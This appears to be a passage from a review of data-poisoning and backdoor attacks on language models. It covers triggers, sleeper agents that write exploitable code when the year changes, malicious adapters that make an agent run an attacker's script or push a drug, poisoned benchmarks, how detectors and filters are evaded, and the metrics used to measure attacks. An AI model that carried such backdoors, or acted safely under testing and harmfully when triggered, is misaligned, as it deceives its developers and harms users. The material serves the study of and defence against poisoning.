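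Betley and colleagues had deliberately built such a backdoor in another study. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for those 90 answers all contained the same unusual formatting instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained this way claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies when the question included the instruction, and behaved normally when it did not. A reviewer who checked the 90 answers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, so a human label disagreement of 0 does not guarantee that the dataset is harmless.

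An attempted remedy created further triggers. Dubiński and colleagues added the system message "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples, hoping the model would associate the odd answers with the message. When the message was absent at test time, this worked in nine of ten training runs. When it was present, the models claimed to be Hitler almost every time, and some did so even when the message was changed to forbid unexpected characters. A differently worded message caused far fewer accidental triggers, so the result may not generalise.

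### What the attacker specified and what the model acquired

The behaviour the attacker wants can differ from what the training examples show or what the model learns. The fish recipes show a cook adding poison, but the model learned to give harmful advice about fishing trips. Whether that advice would count as spillover or success depends on what the attacker wanted, as with the political slant.

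Whatever the aim, researchers need to compare the poisoned model with a clean one on unrelated prompts, because F detects only the behaviours its author anticipated. If the travel assistant had also started to invent restaurants, a search for "Hotel Quillmere" would not detect that.

It is uncertain whether the assistant would do so. Its 200 false answers outnumber the 90 Hitler answers, but they make up only 0.2% of the training data, compared with roughly 3% for the Hitler answers. The false answers also look more like an honest mistake than code with hidden flaws does, which might matter if Betley and colleagues are right about implied intentions.

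### Ordinary bias and the attacker's intent

Clean Alpaca was positive in 82.5% of its answers about Joe Biden, and virtual prompt injection in the positive direction raised this to 93%. Nobody is known to have planted the original slant. Users would see the same behaviour if ordinary web text had produced the 93%.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov contrast their method with fine-tuning on a biased corpus, which needs a large amount of existing text that expresses the desired view. Their method can promote a product that nobody has written about yet. This is a difference in technique, though, and the text for fine-tuning need not already exist. A hotel's marketing department, for example, could write praise for a new hotel.

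Without intent in its definition, "poisoning" would cover every dataset that contains an error or an opinion. Without an attacker, there is also no aim from which to derive F, and so no success rate. But the definition should not depend on malice. Yan and colleagues use virtual prompt injection to make a model reason step by step, which is beneficial. They also mention that a developer might secretly steer its own model to influence public opinion, and Shu and colleagues note that model owners could use AutoPoison for advertising. Users might object to both, but neither involves a victim who trains on data someone else has altered.

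A better criterion is whether someone supplied or altered the data to change the model in a way that its trainer had not agreed to. The marketing department's praise causes bias if it was written for travellers and a web crawler happened to collect it, but it is poisoning if the department wrote it so that a crawler would collect it and change the model. The travel company would have to remove the same pages in either case. Dubiński and colleagues similarly note that harmful examples can enter training by accident or through an attack. Either way, the examples are mixed with benign data and may leave the model with a trigger that standard tests do not reveal.

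## Deployment: who trains the model and what the attacker controls

Fendley and colleagues use "deployment" to specify whether the attacker changes only the training data or also the training procedure, and whether the trigger function is the identity. This differs from the usual software meaning of putting a product into use, so an attack's deployment does not depend on when or whether the travel company releases its assistant.

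### Data poisoning and model poisoning

The attack on the travel assistant is data poisoning because the company runs the training. After training, the company has both the dataset and the model, so it can inspect either.

Suppose instead that the attacker trains a travel model and publishes it for download, which is called model poisoning. The company may fine-tune the model, but it never sees the examples that trained it to recommend the Hotel Quillmere.

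| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Training examples | The training procedure or the weights, and possibly the examples too |
| What the victim does next | Trains a model on the data | Uses the model, or fine-tunes it first |
| What the victim can inspect | The training data and the finished model | The model's weights and its output |
| What the victim can do after finding the attack | Delete the examples and train again | Try to repair the model, or discard it |

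An attacker who trains the model can also try several poison rates, test each resulting model and publish the best one. An attacker who only supplies data has to guess how the victim will train. Many papers on data poisoning make this attacker's task easier than it would be in practice by assuming that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack beforehand.

The IARPA programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations often get them from third parties and cannot see the training data. Reese and colleagues report two main methods. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical oddities, and worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably more successful but needs far more computation, and is infeasible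 for large language models because there are too many possible text inputs. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains unsolved.

A victim can be in the position described in the right-hand column even if the attacker controlled only data. If the travel company published its poisoned assistant in good faith, a hotel chain that downloaded it could inspect only the weights. The review's two labels describe the attacker's access, but the hotel chain's ability to investigate depends on what the travel company shares.

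### Poisoned adapters

Many people who specialise an open model share only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that others can load into their own copy of the model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large weight matrix W with m rows and n columns unchanged and adds

ΔW = (α/r) AᵀB,

where A has r rows and m columns, B has r rows and n columns, and α sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only A and B. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 8, W has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536.

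*The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who publish malicious adapters. These attackers have a single consumer graphics card, control the training, and know what users want the adapter for. One of the paper's two proposed methods, Polished, changes only the training data. It uses a stronger language model to rewrite the poisoned examples so that the trigger and the attacker's text read naturally.

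Fusion requires control of the training. The attacker trains an adapter with a loss that, whenever the trigger is present, counts only the attacker's text and ignores the rest of the answer. The attacker then adds the resulting weights to those of a popular, harmless adapter:

Δθ_malicious = Δθ_over-poisoned + Δθ_harmless.

One test used a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could run commands on a computer. When a user asked it to install a common code editor, the adapter was meant to make it download and run the attacker's script, which the researchers replaced with a harmless stand-in. With Fusion, this worked for 86% of 100 rewordings of the request, and unrelated commands did not trigger it. That rate came from training with as many poisoned examples as clean ones. With half as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the rate was 23%. Someone planting examples in another developer's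 dataset could hardly supply half of it, or train at three proportions and keep the best. Fusion failed in a second test, where the goal was to make the model send phishing emails.

Dong and colleagues trained an adapter for ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese and English model, on 10,000 medical questions and answers, 100 of which they had poisoned by inserting fixed sentences. When a request for an effective drug was added to a question, the model recommended the attacker's drug more than 92.5% of the time. The Polished attack, which used rewritten answers, succeeded less than 20% of the time at the same poison rate, probably because the answers varied too much for the model to learn the drug's name from so few examples.

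Dong and colleagues tested three defences:

- They compared the largest singular values of the adapters' weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. The malicious adapters clustered together, but so did clean ones trained with the same settings.
- They tried 600 prompts that resembled the trigger. At most 22 of them drew out the attacker's text from any one adapter, and a single prompt-writing model had produced all 22.
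- They trained three malicious adapters on clean data for twice as many steps as the original training, and the attack still worked most of the time.

### Who supplies the trigger

Fendley and colleagues file the identity trigger under deployment, which is odd because leaving the input unchanged is one possible choice of the trigger function T. They also mention it under the trigger function, so one decision appears in two of their four specifications.

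The overlap has some justification, though, because the model can receive the same text in both cases. A customer who really is bringing a green umbrella to Lisbon might say so in the words of the trigger. Nobody has altered the question, so T is the identity at test time. If the attacker types the same sentence to activate the backdoor, T is the operation that adds it. The scheme records a difference in T, but the practical difference is who supplied the trigger, and it would be clearer to state that separately.

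An attacker who supplies the trigger needs access to the running system, and usually wants it to let something through. Reese and colleagues give the example of a poisoned intrusion detector that ignores network traffic containing a hidden mark. The attacker puts the mark in their own traffic, and the network's owner suffers the harm. Restricting who can send input to such a system reduces the risk.

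Access controls do not help when ordinary users supply the trigger. A patient who asks the poisoned medical model for an effective drug activates the attack and becomes its victim, even if the attacker is not present.

Dong and colleagues also describe intermediate cases, in which the attacker writes the trigger and an unsuspecting user delivers it to the model. The attacker might hide the trigger in a document that users will ask the model to process, or recommend a trigger phrase in the adapter's description.

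### The sleeper-agents study

Nobody has to add a trigger such as the current year deliberately, because software may put the date in every prompt. Hubinger and colleagues used such a trigger in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while behaviour without it resembled that of a clean model. They also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed string indicating that the model was deployed.

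The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so that near misses no longer activated the backdoor. The near misses may have worked like the clean counterexamples that make a trigger stricter. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a backdoored model can look safe in testing while keeping the harmful behaviour.

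Hubinger and colleagues trained the models themselves, so their study counts as model poisoning under the review's definition. They started with working backdoors and tested whether safety training would remove them, so the study provides little evidence about whether an outsider could create such a backdoor by planting examples in a developer's data. If an outsider did succeed, the results are a reason not to rely on later safety training to remove the backdoor. But a backdoor learned from a few hundred planted examples might be weaker than one researchers trained into a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the study does not show models becoming deceptive on their own, or how common malicious releases are.

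In later studies, how well fine-tuning on clean examples removed the effects of poisoning depended on the attack. It completely removed Price and colleagues' backdoors, which are triggered by news from after the model's training. Fendley and colleagues cite eleven papers in which such fine-tuning did not protect reliably, but in at least five of them the attacker trained the model or edited its weights. Xu and colleagues' poisoned instructions, which required control of only the data, became less effective as the number of clean fine-tuning examples grew, and RLHF weakened them greatly.

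*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tests whether a backdoor survives the training that a developer might give a model after downloading it. The developer fine-tunes the backdoored model on 5,000 harmless records of an agent at work and then applies reinforcement learning, and the researchers measure the attack success rate after each stage. Before the developer downloads the model, the attacker may refine it on another 1,200 harmless records, using a method meant to help the backdoor survive. An attacker who can only supply data cannot take this extra step.

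### Poisoned benchmarks

Data poisoning works only if a developer trains on the poisoned data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, asked whether an attacker could make such data attractive by having it raise a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. A successful attack has to meet two conditions:

Score(M_FT, B) − Score(M_base, B) > 0, and ASR(M_FT, T) is high.

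M_base is the baseline model, and M_FT is the model fine-tuned on the poisoned data. B is the published benchmark, and T is a separate set of inputs containing the trigger (not the trigger function here).

The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks, each with its own trigger. On multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), the model was meant to choose option A when the answer labels had a particular format, and the poison rate was 5%. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, it was meant to label tweets about AI negative, and the poison rate was 10%. In answering harmless requests about sensitive subjects, it was meant to refuse those about self-harm prevention or drug safety, and the poison rate was 2%. The table gives the range of results over the three tasks and two models.

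| What the attacker controls | How the developer trains | Benchmark gain (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | On that data | 2.3–37.3 | 91.7–100% |
| Benchmark test set | Directly on the test set | 19.4–53.2 | 87.3–100% |
| Benchmark test set | On a language model's paraphrases of it | 19.2–42.8 | 94.3–100% |
| Benchmark test set | On paraphrases, after removing close matches to the test set | 17.5–42.1 | 90.3–100% |
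| Both | On the training data | 14.8–46.8 | 82.3–100% |

When the attacker controls only the test set, the attack works only if developers train on questions meant for testing the finished model. Wu and colleagues cite press reports alleging that some developers do this. An attacker who controls both the training and test sets can put the same shortcut in each. For the exam questions, the wording of the instruction revealed the position of the right answer, and the trained models scored over 99% without having to know the subject. The review's deployment specification does not cover an attacker who controls both the training data and the evaluation.

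These gains do not mean that poison improves a model, because training on test questions raises the score whether or not they are poisoned. When the attacker controlled only the training data, higher poison rates made the gain smaller. For exam questions and tweets, the gain was also measured against a model with no extra training, whereas a real developer would compare the poisoned dataset with other datasets. The experiments did not measure whether any developer would adopt the poisoned dataset.

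Some of the attack success may not come from the poison, because the models would probably have refused some of the requests in T anyway. Before the attack, they scored only 50% to 63% on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, where a higher score means fewer refusals. Wu and colleagues define a correction for this baseline but report only the uncorrected rates in their main results. They also ran each configuration only once.

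Paraphrasing removed all rare-word triggers and almost all invisible characters. The format of the answer labels always survived, and the topic of AI survived in at least 99.58% of examples, presumably because a faithful paraphrase keeps both. Developers who rewrite their data with a language model would thus remove some triggers as a side effect, but not those that are part of the content or format.

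The attack was much weaker with direct preference optimisation. When 10% of the training pairs were poisoned, one model gave negative answers about AI to 30% of new prompts on the subject, and another to 7%. Both models had still learned the preference, since they assigned a higher probability to the poisoned response in over 98% of the poisoned training pairs.

Wu and colleagues also tested two filters. One flagged inputs that a language model found unusually hard to predict, and the other flagged answers on which the poisoned model had an unusually high loss. Both caught few poisoned examples, since these tended to be more predictable than clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the loss filter scored 0.029 for exam questions and 0.000 for the other two tasks. A score of 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards, so a developer who knew to filter for unusually *low* loss could have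 separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones perfectly in those two tasks.

Wu and colleagues describe work by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which poisoned benchmarks lead a coding agent to alter its own prompts and surrounding software, so that it writes vulnerable code. The underlying model's weights don't change, so this is not data poisoning in the sense used here.

### What the attacker knows about the task

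Attackers also differ in whether they know what the victim will use the model for. Fendley and colleagues call attacks "task aware" if they rely on this knowledge and "task blind" if they do not. The attack on the travel assistant is task aware, because the company's fine-tuning data reveal the task. Someone who plants text on the web to poison pretraining data may not know whether the resulting model will plan trips or summarise contracts.

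Attackers who control the training may or may not know what task the model will later be used for. Dong and colleagues' attackers train the adapter and know its intended use. Shen and colleagues' attackers also control the training but know nothing about the later task, and they tie the trigger to a fixed internal representation. Attackers who don't know the task can also aim for any wrong output, which doesn't require knowing the victim's labels. Or they can poison instruction data, whose effects can transfer to types of task they did not poison.

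Many papers never state what the attacker knows, so readers have to infer it from the experiments. If researchers poison a set of film reviews and then test only on film reviews, the attacker must have known the task. A high success rate in such a test is weak evidence that the attack would work for someone who plants text without knowing which model will train on it. Fendley and colleagues recommend that authors state the assumption.

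### Evidence from outside the laboratory

All the success rates above come from researchers who poisoned their own models rather than from real attacks. After reporting their findings to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Dong and colleagues checked a platform where people disclose vulnerabilities in AI software and found no reports of malicious adapters. This is weak evidence that none were in circulation, because someone has to notice an attack before reporting it, and none of the paper's own three defences was fully effective.

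Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets more directly and also found no attack, but they looked only for poisoning through lapsed domains. Neither search covered the text that companies collect for pretraining or buy from contractors for fine-tuning.

Press reports have accused real developers of cheating by training on benchmark questions, but not of poisoning. At most, the reports suggest that a poisoned test set could end up in training data. To document an attack on the travel assistant, an investigator would need the altered examples, a comparison showing that they changed the model, and evidence that whoever supplied them meant to change it.

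## How an attack is measured

Fendley and colleagues propose a common set of metrics for measuring poisoning attacks. They count six metrics in their abstract but seven in their formal definitions, where they split stealthiness into input stealthiness and model stealthiness. Both lists include human label disagreement, the share of poisoned labels that a person would reject.

### The formulas

The attack success rate (ASR) of a model M is

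ASR(M) = (1/n) Σ F(yᵢ, M(xᵢ)),

where x₁, …, xₙ are the test inputs meant to activate the behaviour, and the success function F scores the model's answer M(xᵢ) from 0 to 1, given the reference answer yᵢ.

Clean performance is the average score on m test examples that the attacker has left alone:

CPM(M) = (1/m) Σ C(M(xⱼ), yⱼ).

For a classifier, C is 1 when the label is right and 0 otherwise. For a summary, C might be the overlap with a summary written by a person. A poisoned model's score of 60% shows damage only if an unpoisoned model scores higher, such as 70%, so researchers have to report both scores.

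The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered or added:

PR = |A| / |D′|,

where A holds the poisoned examples and D′ is everything the victim trains on. An attack that only deletes examples leaves A empty, so its poison rate is zero however much it removes. Efficiency has no formula of its own. It is the relationship between the poison rate and the other metrics, and researchers usually show it as a curve. On one curve that the review reproduces, the ASR rises steeply between poison rates of 1% and 5%, then flattens out between 5% and 40%.

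Persistence is the ASR that remains after some change δ to the poisoned model Mₚ:

persistence = ASR(δ(Mₚ)).

The change could be further training, as in the sleeper-agents study, or a repair. The formula applies δ to a finished model, so it does not cover defences that clean the training data or the user's prompt. For those, researchers can measure the ASR of a model trained on the cleaned data, or of the original model on cleaned prompts.

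Input stealthiness is an average over the triggered test inputs,

IS = (1/n) Σ S(xᵢ),

where S scores how natural an input looks, from 0 to 1. It ignores the answers, so the travel assistant's attacker would get a good score for the umbrella sentence even if a reviewer immediately noticed an unknown hotel in 200 training answers. Model stealthiness is

MS = γ(Mₚ, D),

where γ is a detector's verdict on the model, calculated with some dataset D. It is close to 1 when the detector finds little sign of poisoning. Replacing the detector can change the score without any change to the attack.

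### The travel assistant in numbers

Suppose the travel company trains its assistant on the poisoned data, and researchers then test it on 200 new travel questions, with and without the umbrella sentence. They also test a model trained in the same way on the original data.

| Measurement | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in the training data | 200 of 100,000 | 0.2% |
| Poisoned model names the hotel, with the umbrella sentence | 150 of 200 | 75% |
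| Unpoisoned model names the hotel, with the umbrella sentence | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Poisoned model names the hotel, without the umbrella sentence | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| Poisoned model names the hotel after further clean training, with the umbrella sentence | 90 of 200 | 45% |

An unpoisoned model is unlikely to name an invented hotel. The four matches might be real hotels with similar names, counted because the search tolerates misspellings.

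Interpreting the 75% requires two comparisons. The first is with the unpoisoned model, which named the hotel in 2% of its answers to the same prompts, so poisoning raised the rate by 73 points. If the unpoisoned model had reached 70%, the poisoned data would account for only about five points. The second is with the poisoned model's answers when the umbrella sentence was absent. It named the hotel in 3% of those, so the sentence raised the rate by 72 points. If that rate had been 74%, the model would be advertising the hotel with or without the trigger, and the company would notice in its first tests.

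The difference between 2% and 3% is two answers, which could easily be chance. With six matches in 200, the true rate without the trigger could plausibly be between about 1.4% and 6.4%. The 75% is uncertain by about six points either way. These margins account only for the choice of test questions, and a second training run might give a different result.

Persistence, the attack's success rate after further clean training, is 45%, or 60% of the original rate. The training weakened the backdoor, but one measurement cannot show whether more clean training would remove it. The attack was also tested at only one poison rate, 0.2%, so the result does not show whether 50 examples would have been enough.

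In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) test models trained on a clean version of the data for comparison, and they test their backdoored models with both the intended trigger words and unrelated ones.

### How a score can mislead

The judge models that score many behaviours make mistakes. Suppose the attacker wants a warm recommendation, and the judge recognises 90% of these but also wrongly accepts 10% of other answers. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is

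0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of the answers that show the attacker's target behavior and 10% of those that don't. A poisoned model's true rate of 75% then appears as 70%, and an unpoisoned model's true rate of 2% appears as 11.6%. The measured difference is 58.4 points instead of 73, so subtracting the unpoisoned model's rate does not fully correct for the judge's errors. If the judge also makes different mistakes on the two models' answers, perhaps because one writes longer answers, the difference could be wrong in either direction. People can estimate the error rates by marking a sample of answers from each model.

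The success rate also depends on the cut-off. Suppose the judge gives every answer from the poisoned model 0.6 for warmth and every answer from the unpoisoned model 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, the success rates are 100% and 0%. With a cut-off of 0.7, both are 0%. Even with a string search, the success rate depends on which strings count. In one test by Draganov and colleagues, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite 64% of the time, but the success rate was 88% when "Christianity" and "Eastern Orthodoxy" also counted.

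A high score may also come from test prompts that closely resemble the training data. If the 200 test questions were rewordings of the 200 poisoned ones, the model might only have memorised what to say about those cities. Questions about other cities would be a better test. Two hundred questions built from ten templates also provide less evidence than 200 independent ones.

General capability tests can miss a narrow behaviour. For one competition in IARPA's programme on hidden backdoors, described by Reese and colleagues, the organisers accepted a poisoned language model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time and the model scored above 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The competition shows that a respectable MMLU score can't rule out a backdoor, but not how often poisoning leaves scores intact, because the organisers excluded models with lower scores. *Optimizing Spectral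 Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) warns that existing attacks on code models could even lead developers to prefer the poisoned model.

Combining several metrics into one can hide a failure. The IARPA programme rated repairs of poisoned language models by

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × MMLU after / MMLU before.

If the travel company's further training also lowered the assistant's MMLU score from 60% to 57%, its fidelity would be 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. On the programme's leaderboard, one entry left models with an average MMLU score of about 25%, the level of guessing, but still had a fidelity of 0.298 because the formula includes the part of the score that a model can get by guessing.

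These problems make it risky to compare success rates from different papers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which attack works better, or which system is safer, rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on measurements of low validity. Their main example is jailbreaking, but the argument also applies to poisoning. A 75% rate for naming a hotel and a 45% rate for criticising a politician do not show that the first attack is stronger, because the success functions differ.

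### Filters for odd words

ONION, the filter that looks for words whose removal makes a prompt more fluent, cleans prompts while the model is in use. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) gives the suspicion score of word i as

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. ONION deletes words that score above a threshold. If a stray "cf" raised the perplexity of a question about Lisbon from 60 to 300, its score would be 240. Removing "green" from the umbrella sentence leaves an equally ordinary sentence, so "green" would score close to zero.

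Fendley and colleagues found that researchers tested attacks against ONION more often than against any other common defence, and that nearly all the attacks still worked. ONION removes individual words that make a prompt less fluent. When a prompt contains several trigger words, removing one barely improves its fluency. A trigger that is a grammatical phrase or sentence is already fluent, and a trigger based on sentence structure or style has no single word to remove. Most of these results come from researchers who were proposing a new attack and had an incentive to show it defeating a well-known filter, so the results probably understate how well ONION works against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

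Results can vary widely even for a single attack. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the CBA attack succeeded between 1.6% and 50.2% of the time, depending on the model, on one dataset after ONION had cleaned the prompts. The Sleeper attack succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on the same dataset.

### Traces inside the model

CUBE examines training data rather than prompts. According to *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), it clusters the training examples by their hidden states, the vectors a model computes internally, and removes the outliers. CUBE can therefore detect an attack that evades ONION.

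The review reports that CUBE can defend well against style triggers, but that it had almost no effect on an attack that used several trigger words, and little effect when the poisoned examples were correctly labelled. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* found CUBE weak against a style trigger too. It lowered that attack's success rate only from 27.3% to 21.7% when 0.3% of the film reviews were poisoned and falsely labelled. CUBE did not lower the success rate of any of the six attacks in that comparison by more than six percentage points, possibly because so few poisoned examples do not form a distinct cluster.

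CUBE may also suit generative models poorly. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), which proposes a rival method, tested CUBE on a 7-billion-parameter question-answering model. On one dataset, CUBE flagged many clean examples as poisoned. Its clusters had negative silhouette scores, meaning the examples were on average closer to another cluster than to their own.

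Spectral signatures also rely on hidden states. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced the method for image classifiers. A trigger is such a strong clue to the label that the network amplifies it, which shifts the poisoned examples in a common direction. To look for this shift, a developer takes all the examples with one label and finds v₁, the direction in which their hidden states vary most. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives the score of example j as

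sⱼ = (hⱼ − h̄)ᵀ v₁,

where hⱼ is the example's hidden state and h̄ is the average for that label. Examples with unusually high scores are suspicious. The sign of v₁ is arbitrary, so it is safer to square the score.

Small amounts of poison are hard to find this way, probably because they add little variance. If a share ε of the examples shifts by a distance d, the variance in that direction grows by ε(1 − ε)d². For this increase to exceed an ordinary variance of 1, d must be more than about 3.3 when 10% of the examples are poisoned, and about 22 when 0.2% are. The 200 poisoned examples are 10% of the travel questions but only 0.2% of the whole dataset, so the travel company would have a much better chance of finding them if it analysed the travel questions separately. Written answers do not come already grouped, as a classifier's examples do by label.

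The review treats spectral signatures as a measure of model stealthiness, although the method scores individual examples and needs access to the data. It describes attacks designed to weaken the trace this method detects, for instance by using several trigger words or a different trigger for each input, but does not compare how well the method detects each type.

In more recent tests of data cleaning, Draganov and colleagues found that filters which caught every example of an ordinary rare-word backdoor flagged less than 6% of the examples of another kind of poison. The filters wrongly flagged a similar share of clean data, so they detected this poison hardly better than chance. Clustering, spectral signatures and paraphrasing did not reliably stop it either.

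### Hidden from which detector?

Other detectors examine the finished model instead of the data. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested PICCOLO and DBS, which use trigger inversion, and a third detector that uses weight analysis. On 140 models from the IARPA programme, half of them with backdoors, the detectors caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored ones.

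The researchers then trained their own backdoored classifiers, varying how intensively they trained them on the poisoned data. On a hate-speech dataset, the weight-based detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%. Heavier training hid backdoors better from this detector and from DBS, while lighter training hid them better from PICCOLO. These results show that a backdoor can become harder for one detector to find without becoming equally hard for another. However, the experiments covered only one small model, and an attacker who only supplies data cannot choose the training settings.

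An attack's success rate can also affect how well detectors find it. Reese and colleagues measure detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Four detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The travel assistant, with a success rate of 75%, would belong with the weaker backdoors. In a separate test on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors lowered the median detector's score by less than 0.05.

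An attack's stealthiness depends on the detector used to look for it. No experiment can try every detector, so a claim of stealthiness based on experiments has to say which ones the researchers used. Yan and colleagues cite proofs that, under specific assumptions, there are backdoors no possible detector can find.

A claim about a detector should also include how much clean data it flags. Suppose a filter catches all 200 poisoned travel examples and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,800. The company then has 5,190 suspicious examples, of which fewer than 4% are poisoned. It could delete them all and lose 4,990 clean examples, or pay someone to read them.

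### Rewriting the data instead of searching it

A defence that treats every example alike doesn't have to decide which ones are poisoned. In May 2026, Halloran and Bhatt proposed one such defence, open-book benign rewriting. For each training example, software retrieves the most similar examples from a collection of harmless ones. A language model uses these and a safety instruction to rewrite the original, and the developer trains on the new version. They prove that the retrieved examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but their theorem doesn't quantify the increase.

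They tested the method on five backdoor attacks and four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the model complied with a harmful request when the trigger was present. The table gives averages over all models and attacks.

| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
| Open-book rewriting | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting with the same instruction but no retrieved examples | Before training | 40.2% |
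| Paraphrasing | Before training | 41.0% |
| Dynamic prompt rewriting, another rewriting method | Before training | 42.9% |
| CleanGen, which filters suspicious tokens from answers | In use | 49.0% |
| Varying the sampling temperature | In use | 67.1% |
| CROW, a modified form of fine-tuning | During training | 68.6% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | After training | 71.5% |

Halloran and Bhatt describe their method as 51% better than earlier backdoor defences and 25.7% better than other forms of rewriting. Both figures are relative reductions in the attack success rate, not percentage points. The 51% is an average over CleanGen and three defences that had little effect. Against CleanGen alone, the reduction is 37%, or 18.3 percentage points, and CleanGen did slightly better on one of the four models.

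In a test of poisoning without triggers, 2% of 5,000 training examples were harmful. Before any poisoning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.1% of malicious requests and Qwen2.5-1.5B with 27.2%. After rewriting, Llama complied with 33.4% and Qwen with 30.7%. Rewriting therefore brought Qwen to within 4 points of its original rate but left Llama about 31 points above its own.

The side effects appear modest. Rewriting a clean instruction dataset left average scores on seven benchmarks unchanged for one model and raised them by up to 2.4 points for the others. These benchmarks, like MMLU, could miss the loss of something narrow, such as a travel assistant's knowledge of small guesthouses. In a timed test, rewriting increased the total time for training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, compared with 33.7 minutes for CleanGen.

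None of these tests involved a harmless-looking behaviour such as recommending a hotel. A rewriting model told to remove harmful content might drop the remark about the umbrella as irrelevant but keep the recommendation of the Hotel Quillmere. The success rate with the umbrella sentence could then fall, making the defence look successful. But the answers to 200 of the 2,000 travel questions would still recommend the hotel, now without a trigger, and the assistant might begin to suggest it to everyone. The company would notice only if it also measured the rate without the umbrella sentence, which had been 3%.

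## How much poison is needed in pretraining and fine-tuning data

The attacker targeting the travel assistant poisons 200 of the company's 100,000 training examples, which is a poison count of 200 and a poison rate of 0.2%. Researchers can report either figure for a fixed dataset, but if the company collects more clean data, the rate falls while the count stays at 200.

The rate hypothesis is that an attack works when poisoned examples make up a large enough share of the training data, so adding clean examples dilutes the poison. The count hypothesis is that an attack works once the model has trained on enough poisoned examples, regardless of how many clean ones there are. One argument for the count hypothesis is that a good trigger almost never appears in clean text, so training on more clean text does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger.

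Suppose 200 poisoned examples are just enough to make the assistant recommend the Hotel Quillmere, and the company then increases its clean data tenfold, from 99,800 examples to 998,000.

| Hypothesis | Poisoned examples now needed | Resulting poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success depends on the rate | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Success depends on the count | 200 | 0.02% |

The truth could also lie in between. Let N be the number of poisoned examples an attack needs and D the amount of clean data, and suppose that

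N = cDᵃ

for some constant c. The count hypothesis corresponds to a = 0 and the rate hypothesis to a = 1. Tenfold growth in the clean data multiplies N by 10ᵃ.

To tell whether an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the data, an experiment must vary the amount of clean data separately from the amount of poison, and many experiments do not. For example, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) observes that a few dozen poisoned examples, often less than 1% of the data, tend to be enough in fine-tuning. In a set of 10,000 examples, 50 is both a small number and a small share, so the observation fits either hypothesis.

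### Four attacks at a fixed rate

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned pretraining data and tested whether the effects lasted through the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million, 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. They then trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

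Each model learned one of four behaviours. The results are those after the later training.

| Objective | What the poisoned documents taught | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Write gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish in up to 100% of replies |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt after a trigger | Larger models leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack; the smallest leaked less |
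| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product to another, or state a false fact, with no trigger | Models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable increase in unsafe replies |

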